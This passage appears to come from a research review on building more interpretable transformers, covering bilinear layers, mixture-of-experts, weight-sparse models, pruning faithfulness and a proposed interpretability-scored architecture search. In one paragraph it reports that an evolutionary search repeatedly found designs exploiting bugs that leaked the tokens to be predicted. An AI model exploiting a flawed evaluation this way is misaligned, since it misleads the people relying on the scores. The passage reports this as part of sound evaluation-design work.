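If only one of the inputs is 1, the two terms cancel and the output is 0. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. Pearce and colleagues found almost this structure in a feature of a six-layer TinyStories model. The feature responds to phrases such as "not bad" and makes positive words more likely to follow. It depends mainly on two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66.

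They acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also ran a broader test on three language models, trying to reproduce the activations of SAE features in the MLP's output from the largest eigenvectors alone. With one eigenvector, the average correlation was about 0.65 on inputs where the feature was active. With two, most features exceeded 0.75. In small image classifiers, the most important eigenvectors also stayed similar between training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. If this held for language models, scores based on these eigenvectors would depend less on the random seed, which would help a search.

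In language models, Pearce and colleagues found that the bilinear design reached the same loss as the alternatives given the same training time, and a marginally higher loss given the same amount of data. But they did not score bilinear and ordinary MLPs on a common measure of interpretability. In deep models, the method also relies on SAEs to supply the output features, and the eigenvectors may be polysemantic. The evidence therefore shows that bilinear layers allow an analysis that is impossible with ordinary ones, but not that people understand the model better as a result. A search that used AutoInterp on individual neurons would probably miss this advantage.

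### Are experts easier to read?

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with a set of separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Many large language models already use this design. Like TopK, it leaves most neurons inactive on any one token, but it switches them on and off in fixed blocks. Researchers disagree about whether routing makes networks more interpretable. If it does, a search could include the number of experts among its settings.

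*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that small mixture-of-experts autoencoders were consistently more monosemantic than dense ones at comparable loss. These toy models were trained on synthetic data with known features, and the paper leaves open whether the result extends to transformers.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 pretrained language models. They used sparse probing on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they picked the few neurons whose average activity differed most between tokens with and without the concept, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often enough for a nearly perfect score, while dense models usually needed more. Models that used a smaller share of their experts per token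 scored higher. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which uses a quarter.

The comparison has several weaknesses:

- Herbst and colleagues matched most of the models by the number of parameters active per token, not by loss. The models also differ in training data and recipe.
- They reported the best result over all layers, and for mixture-of-experts models over all experts too. A model with dozens of experts in each layer gets many more chances at a high score.
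- They tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it, which may change the balance between positive and negative examples.

The last of these could matter a lot because the score is F1, which combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases found. A classifier that always answers yes has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test, but 0.95 if 90% of the tokens sent to an expert contain the concept. The main text mentions no rebalancing after this filter. Sparser routing would probably raise scores through both the filter and the choice of the best expert, so the trend from Mixtral to Qwen3 may be partly an artefact.

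OLMo-7B, a dense model, scored lower than OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same family, even though OLMo-7B has seven times as many active parameters. Capacity is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the effects of selection and filtering remain.

Herbst and colleagues also ran a version of AutoInterp on whole experts, basing the labels on the passages where each expert contributed most. Most experts had an F1 above 0.8. The labels described narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than broad subjects such as biology. The researchers checked 30 experts by writing new sentences from their labels. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it about 80% of the time.

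Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached a less clear-cut conclusion about some of the same experts. For each expert, they found the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one coherent subject should have all 20 in one group. The features fell into an average of 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for a random selection, so the experts have some coherence, but not much. Lasy and colleagues argue that unrelated features can share an expert more easily because they rarely appear together and so seldom interfere. An expert may therefore be polysemantic for the same reason that a neuron is.

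Their explanations, which list several kinds of input for each expert, scored 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b. Herbst and colleagues obtained scores above 0.8, and the gap between those and 0.60 is probably due in part to the two groups trying to explain different things. Describing an expert's strongest contributions is easier than predicting every time the router will select it.

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) doubt that the router is what makes experts specialise, when they do. A router is a single matrix, so tokens with similar internal vectors must go to similar experts. Any pattern in the routing therefore comes from how the rest of the model arranges those vectors, and explaining the pattern is at least as hard as explaining the arrangement. They also found that two models' choices of experts overlapped by about 60% when the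 models answered the same mathematics question, and at least as much when they answered entirely different ones.

More specialised designs may do better. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) proposes a router that favours experts with more interpretable activations. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses tiny experts that can each add only one direction to the residual stream, and classifies 15% of them as monosemantic specialists in topics such as time, geography or finance. Five versions of the routing gave statistically equivalent language-modelling quality, so a search could choose among them for interpretability without giving up that quality.

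### Which choices have loss-matched evidence?

| Design choice | Interpretability compared at equal loss? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on active MLP neurons | Yes, one pair of small transformers | AutoInterp of 0.866 compared with 0.605 |
| Wider dense MLP | No | AutoInterp rose from 0.565 to 0.667 over a 32-fold increase in width |
| Split residual stream | No, the losses differ by 5% | More consistent heads on three noun pairs; weak evidence for separate roles |
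| Bilinear MLP | No common interpretability score | New ways to read the weights, one chosen circuit and a broader test of SAE features |
| Mixture of experts | In toy models; the pretrained models were not loss-matched | Favourable for neurons; disputed for whole experts |

Evidence from models matched on loss also supports limiting the number of non-zero weights. It comes from Gao and colleagues, who measured the size of circuits instead of the readability of neurons. The evidence for other proposals relies more on examples. *Prototype Transformer* replaces attention with a set of learned vectors and reports that some of them come to represent nameable concepts, such as "woman". *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports more separable units at no loss of quality, but it achieves this through pressure applied during training.

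A search over MLP width and the number of active neurons could therefore find real differences in interpretability, at least as measured by AutoInterp. For the other design choices, a search could provide the missing comparison, because it trains many designs on the same data with the same recipe. Its results would be most useful if the researchers published the scores of all candidates, including rejected ones.

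## What does interpretability cost, and does the cost change with size?

An interpretable network may predict less accurately than an ordinary one of the same size, or it may predict just as well but take far more computation to train and run. The most detailed measurements of both effects come from the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI. They released the work in November 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. At equal loss, their sparse models had circuits about one-sixteenth the size of a dense model's, but needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

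### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues used a design close to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, usually with eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. They trained the models on Python code written by larger language models, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code.

At the start of training, every weight can take any value. Over the first half of training, the number of weights allowed to be non-zero falls steadily to a target. After each update, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it large enough. Each neuron keeps at least four non-zero weights, which reduces the risk of dead neurons.

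A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. This makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many channels, which a dense network can do without penalty.

Besides making the weights sparse, the researchers limited activations to about one in four, made the attention heads narrow, and added a dense table of how often one token follows another. The table has a simple meaning, and the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. A search that copied only the weight sparsity might get weaker results.

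### How one circuit closes a string

Besides closing strings, the 20 test tasks include remembering whether a variable holds a set or a string, and closing a list with one bracket or two. The simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand is the one for closing strings:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
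2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to look, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the other neuron's signal from there to the end of the string. A positive signal raises the probability of a double mark, and a negative one raises the probability of a single mark.

These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about the circuit for closing lists, whose six channels have 283 such connections.

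The list circuit provided a better test of whether the explanation was right. One attention head measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If that account is correct, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full, unpruned model made this mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list could also make it add a bracket. Correct predictions about new inputs are stronger evidence of understanding than a small circuit. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse ones.

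### Circuit size at equal loss

To measure the benefit of sparsity, Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on ordinary code. They pruned each model down to a circuit for each task, at a range of target losses. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. When they removed only the circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed.

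The ratio partly reflects counting connections, which favours sparse weights. A 16-fold difference in connections may correspond to a much smaller difference in nodes. But a reader has to trace the connections, so counting them isn't unreasonable.

### What sparsity and width each do

Gao and colleagues varied the number of non-zero weights and the total number of weights separately. In a model of fixed size, allowing fewer non-zero weights made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same reduced both circuit size and loss.

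If a model is made wider but keeps the same number of non-zero weights, each neuron has fewer connections on average. With 100,000 non-zero weights, for example, the average falls from ten per neuron to five when the number of neurons doubles from 10,000 to 20,000. The wider model also has more possible positions for each connection, which helps to explain why the loss falls.

Larger models therefore offered better compromises, but only within the range that Gao and colleagues tested. They report that models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights remain hard to keep interpretable, and Barez and colleagues still list this problem as unsolved. For comparison, the smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, nearly all non-zero.

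Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger, so a search that scores candidates after a short training run could underestimate how large their circuits would be after a full one. Limiting active neurons improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size at first, but stricter limits eventually worsened it.

The best level of sparsity also depends on how interpretability is measured. Gao and colleagues tested whether they could replace each node's activation with one of two values without harming task performance. A node that passes is easier to explain because it only matters whether the node is on or off. Models with more non-zero weights generally did better on this test, although the results were noisy. A search that minimised circuit size would instead favour models with fewer non-zero weights.

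### Why the models need so much compute

A sparse model takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. If the dense model takes a day to train on one GPU, the sparse one would take between about three months and nearly three years.

Much of this is due to hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers, and only about 60 trillion on its other units. A matrix with a few non-zero weights scattered across it makes poor use of the tensor cores. Training adds waste because the program computes updates even for weights it will set to zero, and many neurons still stop activating.

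Better software and training methods could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect to close it. Moving scattered weights around a chip takes extra wiring, even on hardware built for the purpose. They conclude that nobody will be able to train frontier models this way. When he announced the work, Gao named a more modest goal, a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

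### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

If a sparse model could explain an existing dense model, the extra compute would be needed only for the explanation. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of a dense model before every attention step and every MLP. Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also combines the early layers of one model with the later layers of the other, in either order, and rewards the combination for giving the same output as the dense model alone.

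To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues changed a channel in a four-layer sparse model that records the type of quotation mark. They translated the change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat the line "return True" as if it began with "while", had a weaker effect. Both examples were hand-picked, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

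An edit that transfers shows that the models represent some information in matching ways, but they might still process it differently. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a 416-million-parameter transformer to choose the next step in short logical proofs. When they compared circuits from the dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero, groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes about as little as randomly chosen groups would. The sets of attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. The models could still share a mechanism, because two models can carry out the same algorithm in different places, but showing that would take further evidence.

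### Are the small circuits real?

The most serious criticism concerns the pruning. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the main result. On two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at equal task loss. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

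He then found that pruning can produce a circuit for behaviour the model doesn't have. He invented a task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, when it should have found none. The nonsense task was harder than a real pronoun task, which took about ten nodes.

Another experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In all the sentences Drori used for pruning, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. When the two people had the same gender, the full model still got 81% of cases right. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits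 relied only on the opposite of the second person's gender and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

Pruning can also exploit the normalisation step before the output, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing most nodes shrinks the stream, so the step amplifies whatever remains. A few nodes that contributed little in the full model can then determine the answer. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

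Drori blames the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. Some of his criticism may apply less to the original circuits. He set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations, which he now thinks may give more faithful results. Gao and colleagues' successful predictions about long lists also came from the complete model. But the 16-fold figure depends on pruning across all 20 tasks, and nobody has yet shown that it holds under a method that rejects unfaithful circuits.

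### Explaining one weight at a time

A different test avoids pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule could state when a single weight matters. They removed the weight, found where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. They then put the weight back only where the rule applied and measured

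$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

$L_{\text{full}}$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_{\text{rule}}$ is the loss when the weight is present only where the rule applies. A good rule has a recovery near 100% in this calculation, and near 0% when the calculation is repeated with the weight present only where the rule does *not* apply. For one weight in a model from Gao and colleagues, the rule "the token is *import* or *from*" had recoveries of 100% and 0%.

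The researchers counted a weight as explained only if its rule worked reliably on new text. By this standard, they could explain 15% of the non-zero weights in the sparse model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori trained. The figures were 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's sparse one and 0.4% for Pythia-70M, another dense model.

The ranking stayed the same whichever of four language models wrote the rules, although the percentages varied by up to 30 points. However, the test did not match the models on loss. Individual weights in a dense model also tend to have smaller effects, which makes rules harder to find and score. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the non-zero weights remained unexplained, and most of the successful rules only detected particular tokens.

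### Cheaper ways to get simpler circuits

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from finished models and continued training them to use fewer attention connections. They treated the loss as a limit:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\left[|A_l|\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad L \le \tau$$

$|A_l|$ is the number of connections between token positions that layer *l* uses, *L* is the loss, τ is the highest loss allowed, and θ represents the weights. Training increases the pressure toward sparsity when the loss is below τ and reduces it when the loss is above τ.

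The loss limit was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, up from 2.25. Both limits allow a small increase, although the abstract describes the original loss as being kept. The new models used less than half a percent of their attention connections. On standard tasks, their circuits had between 1.4 and 4.5 times fewer attention heads and between 5 and 97 times fewer connections. The head count is the more cautious measure, because a model with hardly any active connections is almost certain to have few in its circuits.

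In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with an existing dense model and approximated its weight matrices as products of two sparse matrices. Each unit between the two sparse matrices connects a few inputs to a few outputs, so researchers can remove it and see what changes. At matched loss, circuits built from these units generally needed fewer active connections than circuits built from transcoders, and the units took less than 1% as much data to fit. Yan and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one matrix at a time in the largest. Replacing all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 required some further training.

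Deleting weights from a finished model can make it harder to interpret. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examines image transformers with 70% of their weights removed. In one of them, DeiT-B, deleting the smallest weights increased the average circuit's share of the network's nodes by 3.75 percentage points. The pruned models also lost more accuracy when random nodes were disabled, so they may have had less spare capacity to leave out of a circuit. The number of non-zero weights is therefore a poor interpretability score on its own, because the effect of sparsity depends on how the network became sparse.

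### Does interpretability always cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the idea that interpretability must reduce accuracy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that simple models often predict as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful variables. One of her examples is a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences, which predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use. Her general reason for expecting such cases is that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable.

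Carmichael and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability with XNAS, their search over image classifiers, but they noted that it holds within the search space they used. Their result is therefore compatible with Rudin's view. Suppose a space contains design A, with an accuracy of 0.80 and an interpretability of 0.5, and design B, with 0.70 and 0.7. Choosing between them means giving up some of one property for more of the other. If a broader space also contains design C, with 0.80 and 0.7, that trade-off disappears, because it came from the limits of the smaller space.

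Any Pareto front with more than one distinct compromise shows a trade-off by definition, but it can't show whether a better design exists outside the search space. Rudin's claim is about all the models someone could build, and finding one good model is enough to support it for a given problem.

The sparse transformer results are consistent with both positions. At a fixed size, more sparsity reduces accuracy. A large enough sparse model can match a dense one's loss and still have smaller circuits, so it is the better model if accuracy and interpretability are all that count. But the dense model needs at most a hundredth of the compute. Korznikov and colleagues found a milder version of this tradeoff, in which extra width made up for having fewer active neurons. Rudin herself accepted that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build.

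Her best evidence doesn't carry over directly to language models, though. A token has no ready-made meaning comparable to a person's age, and nobody has built a fully interpretable language model that predicts as well as the best opaque ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition could be fundamentally useful to a network, in which case no search could remove all of it without losing some performance. But nobody has proved this, and failing to find a better design doesn't prove it.

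### Would a ranking hold at a larger size?

A search over small transformers would be most useful if the designs it selected were also more interpretable at larger sizes. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have ranked several transformer designs by interpretability at one size and checked whether the ranking held at another.

The best indirect evidence is that sparse attention gave smaller circuits in both GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, which has more than 50 times as many parameters. This suggests that at least one large effect can persist in a much larger model. But the evidence covers only two versions of each model, and the tasks differed between the two sizes, so it doesn't show whether the benefit grows or shrinks with size. Gao and colleagues also found consistent effects as they widened their models, but those models all belonged to one family and were trained on the same kind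 of code.

The SAEBench results are less encouraging because the comparisons between sparse autoencoders differed between a small model and a larger one. Karvonen and colleagues ranked interpretability tools, not architectures, but a search that relied on those tools would have the same problem. Researchers can often predict a larger model's loss from smaller models, but they have no comparable formula for AutoInterp scores or circuit size.

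A direct test would take a lot of compute but be simple to design. Researchers could train 72 models, covering eight architectures at three sizes with three random seeds each. Within each size, they would match the models on loss and rank them with the same score, then check how well the rankings agree across sizes. Comparing rankings between seeds at the same size would show how much agreement to expect. One possible score is the explained share of weights, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest as a way to compare architectures but have not yet applied to larger sparse models.

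Such a test could use only tasks that the smallest models can do, such as closing a string. Larger models have abilities that smaller ones lack, and people may most want to understand those abilities. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and they think capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

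## How would a search over small transformers be built?

With no published transformer search for interpretability to describe, the search set out here is a construction, not an experiment. It combines methods from existing searches with the AutoInterp score. It starts from the children's-story models of Korznikov and colleagues, because the evidence is strongest for limiting active neurons. The exact numbers are illustrative. In outline, researchers would:

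1. Generate 50 transformers with randomly chosen settings.
2. Train each one for a quarter of the full schedule, on the same text in the same order.
3. Measure the loss and drop designs that predict much worse than a dense reference model.
4. Compute AutoInterp scores for the rest.
5. Choose parents from the best compromises, mutate them to get 50 new designs, and repeat until 400 designs have gone through training.
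6. Retrain the ten best designs in full, with three new random seeds each, and score them again.

### What the search would vary

Every candidate has five layers and a residual stream 256 numbers wide. Each layer has its own width multiplier *M* (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32) and its own limit *K* on active neurons (8, 16, 32, 64 or none). That gives 30 options per layer and 30<sup>5</sup>, or 24.3 million, combinations. Allowing two, four or eight attention heads, with the same number in every layer, raises the total to about 73 million. If all five layers had to share the same *M* and *K*, there would be 90 designs, and researchers could train them all without a search algorithm.

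Letting *K* differ between layers may help, because Korznikov and colleagues expect early layers to respond to surface patterns in the text and middle layers to carry more of its meaning. The search space leaves out *M* = 64 because too many neurons died at that width. It also keeps ReLU in every MLP so that AutoInterp tests the same kind of neuron in every candidate.

A broader space could contain more surprising designs, but it might be too hard to search. Woehrle and colleagues tested their space of basic operations on BabiStories, an open version of the TinyStories data. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. A standard GPT-2-style transformer reached 9.00, while the designs the search built from scratch averaged 18.36. Starting the search from the GPT-2 design gave 9.12, which did not improve on the baseline. On a smaller Shakespeare dataset, the same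 method matched the baseline from scratch and beat it from the GPT-2 start, at 5.66 compared with 6.14. For children's stories, it seems safer to start with a transformer that already works and vary a few of its settings.

### How long to train each candidate

Fully training one of these models takes 4.9 billion tokens. Woehrle and colleagues gave each of their 1,000 candidates about a quarter of the baseline's training, then retrained the best one from scratch. Training 400 candidates for the same fraction would take about as much training as 100 full runs, and the 30 final models would add 30 more.

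Short training runs can replace full ones only if they rank the designs in roughly the same order, and the evidence on this is mixed. Javaheripi, de Rosa and colleagues (2022), in *LiteTransformerSearch*, trained 1,200 transformers and found that the ranking by prediction error after 500 of 40,000 steps correlated with the final ranking at 0.92. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, trained 20 small transformers on a text notation for molecules, for five minutes and then for two hours, and found that the two rankings correlated at only 0.54.

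One possible reason for the gap is that Wijaya limited training by time. A large model processes less text in five minutes than a small one, so it starts at a disadvantage that it may overcome with more training. The search proposed here therefore trains every candidate on the same number of tokens.

Neither result shows how early an *interpretability* ranking settles. Researchers could find out before starting the search, because Korznikov and colleagues released snapshots of all 35 of their models at every tenth of training. They could score each model at 30% of training and again at the end to see whether the early ranking predicts the final one. The test would be imperfect because the learning rate is still high 30% of the way through a long run, whereas a short run would lower it before stopping.

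The learning rate is another problem because one setting may suit some designs better than others. Wijaya compared four conditions: a language-model agent that could change both architecture and training settings, an agent that could change only training settings, random architectures, and an unmodified baseline. On English text, architecture changes accounted for 81% of the first agent's improvement. On molecules, the agent that could change only training settings did better than the one that could change both. A search for interpretability should also include a tuning-only version. If a dense model with a different learning rate scored as well as the winning design, the architecture would explain little of the improvement.

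Each candidate also needs a check that it has no access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. Early versions of Woehrle and colleagues' code had bugs that gave some designs this access, and every time, the evolutionary search found designs that exploited them. The researchers now run each model twice, once on the full text and once with everything after a given position replaced by padding, and the prediction at that position has to be the same both times. This check takes little compute, and a search that allows unusual designs should include it.

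### Could a simple count replace training?

Javaheripi and colleagues, who created the Lightweight Transformer Search, found that a simple parameter count works well for ranking transformers by prediction error without training them. They counted the parameters in the attention and MLP layers, leaving out the token embeddings, and assumed that more parameters meant lower error.

The researchers tested the rule by fully training 200 random designs, which took more than 25,000 GPU-hours. Ranking the designs by parameter count correlated with their ranking after full training at 0.97 on one dataset and 0.99 on another. For the 1,200 designs from an actual search, the correlation was 0.98, higher than that from training each design for 5,000 steps, which took 2,690 GPU-hours. Shape mattered much less than size. At a fixed parameter count, models ranging from very wide and shallow to very narrow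 and deep had perplexities within 12.8% of the median.

Because the search estimated prediction error this way, it only had to measure speed and memory on the target device. It explored a space of more than 10<sup>54</sup> designs and finished in 2.6 hours on an ordinary laptop processor.

This rule would fail even for loss in the search proposed here, because the designs differ in how many neurons may be active. The sparse model with *M* = 32 and the dense model with *M* = 4 have the same loss, although the sparse one has eight times as many MLP weights. Javaheripi and colleagues' search space did not limit how many neurons could be active.

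The parameter count is a worse predictor of interpretability. The *M* = 32 model has the same number of parameters with and without the TopK step, but its AutoInterp score is 0.866 with the step and 0.667 without it, so no function of the parameter count can account for the difference. A rule that also included *K* might do better and would be worth testing, but four scores from a single random seed can't establish it.

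Adding capacity usually helps a transformer predict better, whatever its neurons do, but AutoInterp scores depend on what the neurons learn to do during training. A shortcut might still exist if some design settings reliably lead to readable neurons. To show this, researchers would need to run a test like Javaheripi and colleagues', fully training and scoring a large random sample of designs.

### Why not share weights?

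A supernet would also avoid the need to train every candidate separately. Javaheripi and colleagues did not use one, partly because its candidates can interfere with each other and their performance ranking within it may not match their true ranking.

Sharing neurons between designs of very different widths is a problem for interpretability. Suppose a supernet has layers of 8,192 neurons, and a candidate with *M* = 1 uses only the first 256 of them. Because the narrow candidate has so few neurons, many of them will probably become polysemantic, each serving several unrelated functions. The *M* = 32 candidate includes the same 256 neurons, so it inherits some of the polysemantic ones, even though it would have had room for a separate neuron for each function if it had trained alone.

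Sharing weights across different values of *K* causes a similar problem. A neuron that trains under both *K* = 8 and no limit must be useful both as one of eight active neurons and as one of thousands. This would probably make candidates look more alike than they would after separate training, so a search would miss the differences it is meant to find. Researchers could test this prediction by training 20 designs with and without shared weights and comparing their AutoInterp rankings. Until someone does, separate training is the safer choice, and it is practical for models this small.

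### What the scoring costs

AutoInterp needs one language-model call to describe each neuron and, if every passage is a separate call, 20 more to test the description. For 100 neurons that makes

$$100 \times (1 + 20) = 2{,}100 \text{ calls per candidate}$$

Scoring all 400 candidates would take 840,000 calls. Loss takes almost no extra computation to measure, so the search should measure it first. If half the candidates fail the loss check, only 420,000 calls remain. The median request time in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* was 1.15 seconds. At that speed, the remaining calls would take five and a half days one after another, or less than seven hours with 20 running in parallel.

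Putting all 20 passages for a neuron into one request would reduce the calls per candidate to 200. It would probably also change the scores, because the language model could compare the passages instead of judging each on its own. Either format could work, as long as the search uses the same one throughout.

Researchers could also test fewer neurons. With 100 neurons, the 95% intervals in Korznikov and colleagues' results extend about 0.05 to either side of the score. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so 25 neurons would give about 0.10 and 400 would give about 0.025. Testing 25 neurons takes 525 calls and is enough to separate a model at 0.6 from one at 0.87. That would be a reasonable first pass, with larger samples for designs near the front. The 30 final models should be tested on 400 neurons each, which takes 252,000 calls in total. They also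 need new scores, because luck has probably inflated the scores used to select them.

When layers have different widths, a random sample of neurons can come mostly from the widest layer. In a model with one layer of 8,192 neurons and four of 256, about 89% of the sample would come from the wide layer, so a design could score well with one readable layer and four unreadable ones. Drawing 20 neurons from each layer avoids this. The search also needs a rule for dead neurons, since AutoInterp can't test a neuron without passages that activate it. The simplest rule is to reject any candidate in which more than 5% of neurons are dead.

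### Three ways to combine loss and interpretability

A weighted sum turns the two measurements into one score:

$$S(a) = I(a) - w\,L(a)$$

The search can score each design *a* as *I* − *wL*, where *I* is the design's AutoInterp score, *L* is its loss, and *w* is how much AutoInterp score the researchers would give up to lower the loss by one unit. This formula is easy to program, and any search algorithm can use it.

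A weighted sum requires choosing *w* in advance, and it can also miss good compromises. Suppose three designs have accuracy and interpretability of (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9), so none dominates another. With equal weights, the outer two score 0.55 and the middle one scores 0.50. Shifting the weights toward either goal raises the score of one outer design and leaves the middle one at 0.50. A search that maximizes the weighted sum would therefore never select the middle design, even for someone who wanted a balanced model.

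A Pareto search, such as one that uses NSGA-II, would keep all three and show how much loss each gain in AutoInterp costs. The drawback is that the search spends part of its budget on designs nobody would use, such as very readable models that predict badly. (Not every search that reports a Pareto front keeps all of it. Javaheripi and colleagues retain only the lower convex hull of their results, which would discard the middle design just as a weighted sum does.)

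The third method sets a limit on loss and maximises interpretability under it:

$$\max_{a} \; I(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(a) \le (1 + \varepsilon)\,L_{\text{ref}}$$

$L_{\text{ref}}$ is the loss of a reference model, such as the dense one with *M* = 4, and ε is the increase the researchers will accept, say 2%. A 2% increase in loss is easier to discuss than a value of *w*. The method also keeps the winner's loss close to the reference model's or below it, which makes a loss-matched comparison easier. During the search, the reference model must also be trained for only a quarter of the schedule, because almost no candidate could meet a limit set by a fully trained one.

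A strict limit can also exclude useful intermediate designs. A design with a loss 3% above the reference might be one mutation away from an excellent design below the limit, but a search that discards it immediately will never try that mutation. A sensible combination is to run a Pareto search with a loose limit of perhaps 10%, which saves language-model calls, and apply the 2% limit only to the fully trained finalists.

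### Choosing among four real models

The four models that Korznikov and colleagues scored are enough to try these methods on. Each MLP has two matrices of 256 × 256*M* weights, so each layer has 131,072*M* MLP weights.

| Model | MLP weights per layer | Validation loss | AutoInterp | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, *M* = 1 | 131,072 | Highest of the four | 0.565 | No |
| Dense, *M* = 4 | 524,288 | Same as the sparse model | 0.605 | No |
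| Dense, *M* = 32 | 4,194,304 | Lowest of the four | 0.667 | Yes |
| Sparse, *M* = 32, *K* = 8 | 4,194,304 | 1.466 | 0.866 | Yes |

Korznikov and colleagues give a numerical loss only for the sparse model and say that the dense model with *M* = 4 matches it. They plot the losses of the other two models. The order of the losses follows from their finding that loss always falls as the MLP gets wider or more of its neurons can be active.

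The sparse model dominates the dense one with *M* = 4, because it has the same loss and a higher AutoInterp score. The narrowest model is worse than all the others on both measures. That leaves the two models with *M* = 32, one of which predicts better while the other has more readable neurons.

With a weighted sum, the choice between them would depend on *w*. Suppose the wide dense model's loss is 0.1 lower than the sparse model's. The sparse model's AutoInterp score is 0.199 higher, so the search would select it only if *w* is below 1.99. If the search instead limited loss to 1.466, it would select the sparse model, which has the highest AutoInterp score of the three models that qualify.

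Searches for small transformers usually also limit the size of the model. A limit of 524,288 MLP weights per layer, which corresponds to *M* = 4, would remove both models on the front. The dense model with *M* = 4 would then win regardless of how the search combines loss and interpretability, with an AutoInterp score of 0.605 instead of 0.866.

The sparse model would still exceed the limit if the search counted computation instead of stored weights. Only eight neurons per layer send anything to the output, but the network has to calculate the input to all 8,192 to identify the eight most active. That takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token in each layer, which is half as many as in the wide dense model but four times the limit.

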